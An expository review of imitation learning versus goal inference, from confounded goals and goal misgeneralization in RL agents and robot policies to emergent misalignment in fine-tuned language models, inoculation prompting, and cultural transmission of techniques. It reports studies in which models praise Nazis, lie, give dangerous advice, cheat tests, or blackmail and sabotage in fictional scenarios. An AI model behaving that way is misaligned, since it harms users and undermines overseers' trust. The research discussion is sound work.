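Plain cloning did better with two sets of positions than with one on five of the six tasks, so extra information doesn't always hurt. The correction helped on all six, though only barely on the humanoid, and it requires engineers to know in advance which input is misleading. De Haan and colleagues' search for the right inputs doesn't require this knowledge, but when Wen and colleagues tested it, it did no better than plain cloning with two sets of positions on any of the four tasks where they could run it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the search failed to separate the body's many measurements into distinct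 causes.

### The red door and the left room

A confounded goal is a special case of reward ambiguity, in which the competing explanations are ordinary and both may be plausible. In the corridor, the person may want the parcel in the left room or behind the red door, wherever that is. Call these goals "left" and "red". After n demonstrations, the observer's odds are

P(red | walks) / P(left | walks) = [P(walks | red) / P(walks | left)] × [P(red) / P(left)]

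As long as the left door is the red one, both goals require the same steps. With β at 1, someone with either goal steps left with probability 0.88 each time. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, however many walks the observer has seen. An observer who initially thought "left" was three times as likely as "red" will still think so after watching.

A walk in which the red door is no longer on the left would quickly distinguish the two goals. Suppose the right door is now red and the left door is grey, and the person again walks left. Each step has probability 0.88 under "left" and 0.12 under "red", so it multiplies the odds in favor of "left" by about 7.4. After four steps, the odds have grown by a factor of about 3,000.

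The same thing happens when the learner estimates a reward function. Let the reward be a weighted sum of two features:

reward = w₁ × (parcel in the left room) + w₂ × (parcel behind the red door)

Each feature is 1 if true and 0 if not. Before the painters come, a delivery to the left room earns w₁ + w₂ and a delivery to the right room earns 0. The two weights affect the predicted behavior only through their sum. If the person delivers nine parcels in ten to the left, the maximum-entropy method sets the sum to 2.20, and every pair of weights with that sum fits perfectly. Once the right door is red, the left room earns w₁ and the right room earns w₂, so the learner's choice depends on the difference between the weights, which the demonstrations never revealed:

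| w₁ (left room) | w₂ (red door) | Left deliveries before painting | Left deliveries after painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 5.00 | −2.80 | 90% | over 99% |

Many learning programs break such ties by choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. Here, that gives each feature a weight of 1.10. Adjusting the weights step by step from 0 gives the same result, because two features with identical counts always have identical gradients. After the painters leave, both rooms score 1.10, so the learner has no basis for preferring either. This fairly reflects the evidence, but if the learner simply picks the room with the higher score, its choice won't show that the two were tied.

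The equal split also depends on how the learner represents the features. Suppose its camera makes the door's color stand out, so the red-door feature is 2 instead of 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.44 for the left room and 0.88 for the red door. A delivery behind the red door has a reward of 2 × 0.88, or 1.76, compared with 0.44 for the left room, so after the repainting only 21 percent of parcels go left. Although the demonstrations are the same, the learner now favors the red door because its input makes color more prominent than position.

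### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The best-known early experiments on this kind of failure used reinforcement learning, so the agents received the true reward during training instead of inferring one from demonstrations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, since in both cases more than one goal fits everything the learner has experienced. The paper uses Rohin Shah's term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

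Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent can pick up coins on its way without aiming for them, which makes success rates misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a similar experiment in which a standard agent collected the coin in 59 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 56 percent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

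Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had favored color over shape, so its choice depended on how it processed its input, as it did for the learner with the color-sensitive camera.

Even a single agent's goal can be hard to identify. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the part that chose actions took the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent got there. Apparently, the part that estimated reward had learned to value the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to keep moving right.

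*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to follow a partner. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training, an expert partner sometimes visited them in the correct order, so following the partner was a good way to find it. The agent earned reward only for visiting the right spheres itself, not for following the partner.

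At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards, which gave it enough information to detect the problem. Reinforcement learning had taught the agent to imitate its partner because, in every training game, doing so also meant visiting the right spheres.

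Unlike most of Shah and colleagues' examples, this one wasn't designed to fail in this way. They acknowledge that deliberately constructed cases provide little evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

Cloned robot policies show the same pattern when a camera angle or background always appears with a particular task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The two tasks came from different laboratories' recordings, and the policies evidently chose between them based on how the scene looked.

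They reproduced the effect on a real robot arm with π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and demonstrations of a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction.

If the viewpoint already determines which task comes next, using the instruction can't improve such a policy's predictions in training, just as adding "left room" can't improve a prediction based on "red door". Xing and colleagues suggest that policies rely on the image because scenes differ far more between laboratories than instructions do. This is the tie-breaking effect from the corridor on a larger scale. They support this explanation with an analysis of linear models, but did not measure the effect in the robot policies.

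A policy may also ignore an instruction because the instruction's words were rare in training, as the RoboJEPA researchers suspected of π0.5 and the word "lift". But policies can use words when the images alone don't determine what to do. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) used behavior cloning to train models to play video games. In one game, the exit of a maze opens only after the player presses three red buttons. The models often missed a button when they had no instruction, but models of every size succeeded substantially more often when given the instruction "press the red button". Each condition had only five runs, and the models could follow only simple instructions similar to those in their training data.

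### Varying one thing at a time

The obvious remedy is to vary the training data so that the goal and the other feature don't always occur together. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the test levels. Their maze agents needed more variation. When the researchers varied the position of a piece of cheese within one corner of the maze, the agents kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large, because small variations still left "go to the corner" as a fairly good rule.

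For the real robot arm, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. They also tried a cheaper method, using an image-generating model to show each existing recording from the other viewpoint. They then gave each instruction from the viewpoint it had not gone with in training. The shortcut score is a human rating of how far the robot did the task that the viewpoint suggested:

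| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each with its own viewpoint | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object improved the policy's performance on the original two tasks, even though the researchers recorded no new demonstrations of those tasks. The policy learned from the added data that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task.

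More varied demonstrations can also make a policy generalize worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. The policy's success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the viewpoint alone identified the task. Spreading the same ten viewpoints across all the tasks would have removed that clue.

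They also derive a formula for how strongly the task and the viewpoint go together in a mixture of two equally large datasets that share neither tasks nor viewpoints:

strength of association = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the association is 1, the maximum. If each dataset has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, and they appear in every combination, C is 8 and the association falls to a third.

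This makes variety within each dataset seem more effective than it is. The formula divides the information that the viewpoint gives about the task by the total variety, and only the total variety has grown. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from, which narrows the task to four of the eight. Removing this clue completely requires the datasets to share tasks and viewpoints, as the third object allowed them to do.

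Engineers can vary only the features they suspect matter, such as the door's color, and a building has countless others that never change while a robot is learning. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead keep every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals require different actions. In the repainted corridor, it would notice that "left" and "red" now lead to different rooms, and ask. But so many goals will fit that some of them will conflict almost everywhere, and the learner may never stop asking.

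The learner also has to represent the alternative goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Asking always improved performance, but agents that used their own internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes. The researchers found signs that this internal state did not represent the coin at all, and an agent that doesn't represent the coin can't be unsure whether it should be going for it.

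### Whether larger models avoid the problem

Yue and colleagues argue that scale is a practical remedy, because larger cloned models trained on more data rely more on true causes. They began with a small version of the brake-light problem. A network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. It learns from a driver who always brakes for obstacles and never otherwise. They score it by

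c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 for the obstacle and 0.1 for the light scores 2.2, and one that does the reverse scores −2.2. Networks with more layers learned faster to brake for the obstacle. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have solved the problem.

They then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of people playing video games. The models receive screen images and a record of previous actions, so they can learn to predict the next action from previous actions rather than from the images. To measure this, the researchers replaced about half the images with images from other scenes in the same game, kept the actions the same, and recorded how much the model's output changed. The change was generally greater for larger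 models and larger datasets, except with the smallest dataset of 30 million frames.

This supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The measure shows how much a model relies on images rather than on its previous actions, which is relevant to the copycat problem. But the images contain misleading features too. A driving model that braked whenever it saw the dashboard light would respond strongly to a change of image, so it would score well. The results also don't confirm that depth is what helps, because the 600-million-parameter model has fewer layers (9) than the 150-million-parameter model (10).

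The larger models played somewhat better. In a simple racing game, the largest averaged 36.8 seconds per lap, compared with 41.1 for the smallest. In a shooting game, the largest averaged 26.6 points and the smallest 25.3, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Scale can help with the brake light because, each time an obstacle appears, the recordings show the driver braking while the light is still off. A better learner, or one with more examples, can use those moments. If the red door is always on the left, the recordings contain no such exceptions, and going to the red door and going left fit them equally well, whatever the size of the model. More data helps only if some of it comes from a corridor with different doors. Open X-Embodiment had over a million recordings, and the policies trained on it still went for the can.

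### Which failure does more damage

A confused copier often fails visibly. The simulated walker falls over, and the car at the traffic light stays where it is. In the corridor, a copycat that had learned from a person waiting for a door to open would stand outside it with the parcel, and somebody would soon notice. But a learner with the wrong goal carries each parcel to the wrong room, finding another route if a ladder blocks the corridor, and nobody may notice the mistake until the person who ordered the parcels complains.

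Shah and colleagues compared both kinds of failure in the same agent. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. Doing nothing or moving at random in this game usually earns a reward of 0 or 1. With the misleading partner, the agent kept its skill at getting past obstacles and used it to collect one penalty after another. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an incapable one can only cause accidents.

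Accidents can be serious even when the system has no wrong goal. A car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian because its dashboard light is off has no wrong goal in any useful sense, and the failure is visible only when it is too late. Cloned policies also don't always fail clumsily. Xing and colleagues' robot arm relied on the wrong input, the viewpoint, and carried out the wrong instruction, which would have looked like correct behavior to someone who hadn't heard the instruction.

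## What language models infer from the examples they are trained to copy

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is behavioral cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. Joshi, Li and colleagues note in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) that the state always changes predictably, because each new token is added to the end of the text.

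Developers usually train a language model to copy examples in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text by people with many different aims. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of requests and answers that show how an assistant should reply. Both stages usually minimize the same log loss used to train other cloned policies.

Log loss rewards accurate prediction by any method. Suppose a model trains on logs from a help desk where visitors ask for directions. Honest guides wrote 90 percent of the logs, and they give the right direction 95 percent of the time. Pranksters wrote the rest, and they give the wrong direction 95 percent of the time. A model that has learned only the overall average assigns a wrong direction a probability of 0.14. A model that also estimates who is writing predicts much better. After two wrong directions in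 one log, the probability that the writer is a prankster is 0.98 by Bayes' rule, and the probability of a third wrong direction is 0.93. If the third direction is wrong, the second model's loss is 0.07 and the first model's is 1.97.

Predicting an author well can therefore require representing the author's goal. In this example, though, a simple rule that a third wrong direction usually follows two others would work just as well, without representing anyone's goal. If a visitor instead asks the same guide when the next fire drill is, a model that represents the guide as a prankster would predict a lie, while the simple rule wouldn't apply because it covers only directions.

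According to one proposal, the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate the many characters in its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that this proposal does not predict how coherent that character will be.

Pretrained models learn a lot about how people behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared them with versions that developers had trained further to give answers people prefer. In strategic games with several rounds, where people reward cooperation and retaliate, the pretrained models were better at predicting human choices by nearly ten to one. The further-trained versions better predicted choices in one-shot textbook games, where people more often do what game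 theory recommends.

### The same insecure code with a different request

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

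How often the models gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had picked afterward because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is probably the fairer figure.

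Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets:

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Teaching purpose | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The teaching dataset matters most because its answers are identical to those in the insecure dataset. If copying those answers were enough to cause the problem, both datasets should have caused it. Only the requests differ, and they change what the code suggests about its author. Someone who slips a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program is careless or malicious, while someone who writes the same flaw for a security class is helping. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching dataset is harmless because its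 answers make sense without a malicious author. Similarly, the blanket in the head-touch experiments gave the infants an ordinary explanation for an odd action.

A cloned policy ties actions to situations, so another possible explanation is that the model learned to misbehave only when a request resembles the ones in the teaching dataset. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. After training on the teaching dataset, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1 percent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent. In GPT-4.1, at least, the teaching purpose had partly hidden the misalignment instead of preventing it.

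### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

In October 2025, two groups published a training method called inoculation prompting, which resembles the teaching control. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior or makes it unsurprising, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The resulting models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers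 to other questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20 percent to about 3 percent.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the behavior less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose the help-desk model gives a wrong direction a probability of 0.05. An example containing that direction then has a loss of 3.0. If the example first states that the guide is a prankster, the model might already give the wrong direction a probability of 0.9, and the loss is only 0.11. When there are two possible answers, training pushes the model toward the demonstrated one with a strength of 1 minus its probability, so the strength falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

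The experiments partly support this explanation. Instructions that mentioned neither malice nor errors in the code failed to inoculate, even one worded much like an instruction that worked. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions usually worked better if they drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases.

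In the fifth case, a pretrained model was trained on programs that passed a visible test by cheating. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, but they still reduced its cheating afterward. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out the unwanted trait before training. Reduced surprise therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why these prompts work.

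Wichers and colleagues also used the method on a confounded feature. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. During training, they told the model to give reviews about ambiance higher scores. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best version of this instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confounded data. The method required no new demonstrations, but somebody had to know which feature was misleading. Wording also mattered in an experiment on flattery, where changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

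The unwanted behavior can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with inoculation gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest. The same instruction did not have this effect on the original model. They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against examples that teach it to answer as Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of replies to such questions. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training suppressed this in nine of ten models. When they used that instruction again in testing, the rate was nearly 100 percent.

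The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the behavior back at substantial rates. A model that had learned the behavior as a response to a request should not show it when told not to. This model seems to have associated the behavior partly with the wording of the instruction.

### Whether the model represents a malicious author

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first reports might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each have more than 200 billion parameters. When misalignment appeared, it usually came late. Models had learned an average of 93 percent of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint without reliable misalignment, so they evidently didn't need to take on a malicious character to learn most of the task.

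Models' internal activity also provides direct evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthens, and found patterns related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening individual patterns in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

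Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to test prompts that were more similar to its training prompts. They reject the idea that the model switches to a generally evil character. They measured similarity before fine-tuning, as the distance between the model's internal representation of each test prompt and the average for the training prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Models that the researchers simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Presenting the same training content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

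Different training datasets may not produce the same internal change. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the internal direction associated with misalignment reduced the misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing a direction taken from the insecure-code version of the same model instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

These results are evidence against a single evil character that appears everywhere, but they don't rule out one that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own findings. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This result is hard to explain with any account based on malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent even in these examples, but they offer no independent evidence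 that it does.

We can still only infer that these models represent an author's goal. The teaching control shows that context changes what a model generalizes, and Vetter and colleagues show that certain internal patterns affect its answers. Neither result shows that the model compares possible aims to find which would explain the text, as an inverse planner does. The patterns might represent an aim, or a style of writing that villains and bad advisers share.

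### Training on reasons as well as actions

Developers can also put the reasons for good behavior into the examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this on fictional situations where a model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples:

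| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant avoids the unethical act | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant avoids it and discusses its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two sets of examples show the same choice in similar situations, so the difference between 15 and 3 percent suggests that the explanations helped. The result for the advice examples is more surprising because in those conversations the user, not the assistant, has to decide what to do. A model that had only learned to copy particular actions would have learned little from them that it could use in the test.

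The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit Anthropic's published account of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, so the general quality of the answers may also have mattered. Anthropic was also testing its own models. A study from Anthropic's fellowship program had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a model followed its intended values better in new situations if it trained on texts explaining them before training on examples of the behavior.

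### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

In 2025, Chu and colleagues argued that supervised fine-tuning memorizes whereas reinforcement learning generalizes. Emergent misalignment is a counterexample to the claim about fine-tuning, since fine-tuning on code changed answers to questions unrelated to code. Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples also generalized well through fine-tuning alone, and they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. The content of their examples made a large difference even when the training method stayed the same.

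Reinforcement learning also usually trains a model on its own attempts, while ordinary fine-tuning often uses text from another source. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of this difference without rewards. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt, and used the same prompt in testing. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6 percent if another model had. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from training on the model's own text rather than from the reward.

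### Learning what counts as a correct answer

A reward can be easier to learn than a demonstrator's habits. A math problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and behavior cloning trains a policy to match how often the demonstrator would write each one. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a learner could instead work out which answers are correct and give any one of them.

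Suppose a learner answers questions about where parcels should go, and there are two possible marking schemes. The strict scheme accepts only "left", while the lenient one accepts "left" or "right". The strict scheme is the real one, so a demonstrator who is always correct always answers "left", which fits both schemes. The lenient scheme also allows a policy that answers "left" to every question in the training data and "right" to every other question. This policy's log loss on the training data is 0, the lowest possible. Minimizing the loss over all the policies that either scheme allows therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a new question. A learner that compares the schemes can answer "left", because both accept it.

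Joshi and colleagues' method extends this to longer lists of schemes. Each scheme starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose accepting schemes have the most total weight. It then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator but is not told whether its own was right. It discards every scheme that rejects the demonstrator's answer and doubles the weight of the remaining schemes that reject its own answer.

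The total weight never increases, but every mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, so the number of mistakes can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of schemes. With 1,000 schemes, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many correct answers each question has. A simple majority vote among the schemes that still fit can make hundreds of mistakes.

The guarantee holds only if the true scheme is on the list. It doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning fails in practice, and a real network is unlikely to switch to "right" on every new question. The method in this form would be impractical for a large network because it keeps a separate weight for every possible scheme.

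The learner may also never determine which scheme is true. In the parcel example, it answers "left" every time and the demonstrator agrees, so it keeps giving the strict and lenient schemes equal weight. Even a thousand correct answers would not show whether "right" would have been acceptable.

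## When copying the method works better than inferring the goal

Copying the method works better when the method accounts for something the learner doesn't know about the goal or the world. A learner that ignores the method can then fail even if it has inferred the right goal.

### The loose tile

Suppose the tile in the corridor is loose, and stepping round it takes extra effort equal to 0.2 of an ordinary step. A learner that wants the parcel in the left room and believes the floor is sound saves that effort by walking straight over the tile. If one walker in 50 trips on it, and a fall is as bad as 30 extra steps, then walking over the tile adds the equivalent of 0.6 steps per walk on average. A learner that copies the demonstrator's walk adds only 0.2 and never trips on the tile, even though it doesn't know why it is stepping round it.

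The first learner may not find out for a long time. After 20 walks, about two out of three such learners would not have fallen (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) and would still have no reason to think the detour was useful.

A learner that is unsure about an unexplained step should copy it if

q × L > c

where c is the cost of the step, q is the probability that it has a purpose, and L is the average loss from leaving it out if it does. With L at 0.6 and c at 0.2, copying pays when q is above one third. If a fall would break a leg and cost 300 steps, copying pays when q is above 1 in 30.

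The value of q depends largely on where the method came from. One person's sidestep may be a habit, but a method that many people have kept after trying others is more likely to serve a purpose, even if none of them knows what it is.

### Techniques that nobody can explain

A method is causally opaque if the learner cannot see or deduce how it works. The best-known example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, is the preparation of bitter manioc, or cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the solids. They boil the liquid and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

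Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A cook who wanted food that tasted right and made nobody sick could reasonably stop there and save days of work. But the remaining cyanide can damage nerves over several years, and by then it would be very hard to connect the illness with a missing step. In the formula, L is large, but the cook would estimate from experience that it is zero.

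*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying without understanding works only as long as the situation stays the same. A cook who has only copied the method can't tell which steps she may change if she runs short of water or moves somewhere with a different variety of manioc.

Knowing the goal may not help much when the technique is complicated. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) describes European explorers whose ships froze into the ice in northern Canada. They knew they needed warmth, food and fresh water, but they often died even when they had time and supplies. The exceptions had learned from the local Inuit, who made clothing from caribou killed in autumn, when the skins insulate best, and got fresh water by melting sea ice old enough to have lost its salt. Someone who only knows that clothes should be warm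 is unlikely to guess that the season of the hunt matters. These cases aren't a clean test of copying, though, because the Inuit could also explain their methods.

### A wheel that improved without a theory

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technique can improve while the people using it learn nothing about why it works. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, making 20,736 combinations. The speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's center of mass started.

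The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Afterward, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would be faster:

| Measure | First student in the chain | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed, meters per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Correct predictions out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

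The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154 meters per hour, so the chains achieved about 70 percent of the improvement possible after the first student. The students' predictions stayed only slightly above the 3.3 expected from guessing.

In another 14 chains, each student also passed on a short written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 6 got one that covered both factors and 32 got one that covered a single factor. Those 32 understood that factor better than students without a theory did, but understood the other factor worse. They had mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they saw little evidence of what it left out. A learner that plans from an incomplete model of the world may also miss evidence of what its model leaves out.

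The experiment suggests that people can improve a technique without understanding it if they can see which versions worked. It didn't compare copying with goal inference, because the students all knew the goal and most kept changing the settings.

Later versions of the experiment cast doubt on the finding that understanding doesn't grow. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, researchers in Lyon used longer tests and found that understanding rose along with the wheel's performance. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg. Speeds rose again, and the written theories improved over the first four generations. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to either, and the researchers called the test flawed because people had practiced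 building wheels, not comparing them.

However, every Gothenburg chain passed on written theories, so a participant could produce a good theory by improving on the one they received. Understanding may well grow along with a technique, but passing on theories made no noticeable difference to wheel speed in Lille, so explicit understanding probably wasn't what made those wheels faster.

### Whether learners need to see the actions

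*Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution* (Caldwell and Millen, 2009) tested whether people who see only a finished product do worse than people who watch someone make it, as we would expect if copying the method matters so much. In the experiment, 700 people in 70 small groups built paper airplanes. The experimenters varied whether people could imitate the actions of earlier builders, emulate their finished planes, or receive teaching. Any one of these was enough for planes to improve as new builders replaced old ones.

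Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, found similar results with baskets. Chains of people who could only examine earlier baskets improved as much as chains that watched or were taught, even though they didn't copy the baskets very faithfully. Teaching did, however, produce sturdier baskets.

A less familiar task gave the opposite result in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task* (Wasielewski, 2014). Groups built weight-bearing devices from reed and clay. Those that could watch others building improved over time, while those that saw only finished devices did not.

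The likely reason is that some products reveal how to make them. A paper airplane shows its folds, so a person who reproduces the plane also recovers most of the method. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, a paper about toolmaking in New Caledonian crows, contrasts such products with stone tools, because a novice can't tell from a finished tool exactly how the maker struck the stone. Zwirner and Thornton agree that working backward from a product is less plausible when its construction is more opaque.

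So a technique can be opaque because the learner can't see how to do it, as with the reed and clay device, or because the learner can see every step but not why it is necessary, as with manioc. Caldwell and Millen's result shows that people don't always need to watch the actions, but we can infer little from it about manioc, where cooks who see the steps may be tempted to drop some.

Heyes concludes that imitation, which she defines narrowly as copying how the body moves, matters for social skills but not for technical ones. Making a stone hand axe takes hundreds of hours of practice, and the result depends on where and how hard the hammer strikes, not on copying someone's hand movements exactly. But even if Heyes is right about movements, copying the sequence of steps can be important for technology. A manioc cook can hold the grater any way she likes, as long as she grates the root and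 waits two days.

Gergely and Király, in *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation*, argue that people pass on even opaque techniques by emulation. They suggest that when an adult seems to be teaching, an infant treats the unexplained part of the action as a subgoal and achieves it in its own way. In one of their head-touch studies, 12 of 27 infants touched the lamp with their heads, but half of those lifted the lamp to their heads instead of leaning down to it. In another, 14 infants saw the adult light the lamp with her hand as well as her head, and only one copied the head touch. Evidently, infants don't copy an action exactly just because it is odd.

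A learner of this kind would keep off the tile but might jump over it, which is just as safe and could lead to a better method. But it may also change something important. In the study with 27 infants, seven of the 12 who copied the head touch brought head and lamp close together without touching, which couldn't light the lamp. This didn't matter for the infants, since they could use their hands. But a cook who takes "let it stand" as the subgoal and cuts the time from two days to an hour could lose the protection.

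### Customs and signals

Copying works better when an action follows a convention, because the action's meaning depends on its form. If people in a building knock three times to announce a parcel and twice to announce a visitor, a learner that infers only the goal of announcing a parcel can't work out how many times to knock. One knock would take less effort, but nobody would know what it meant.

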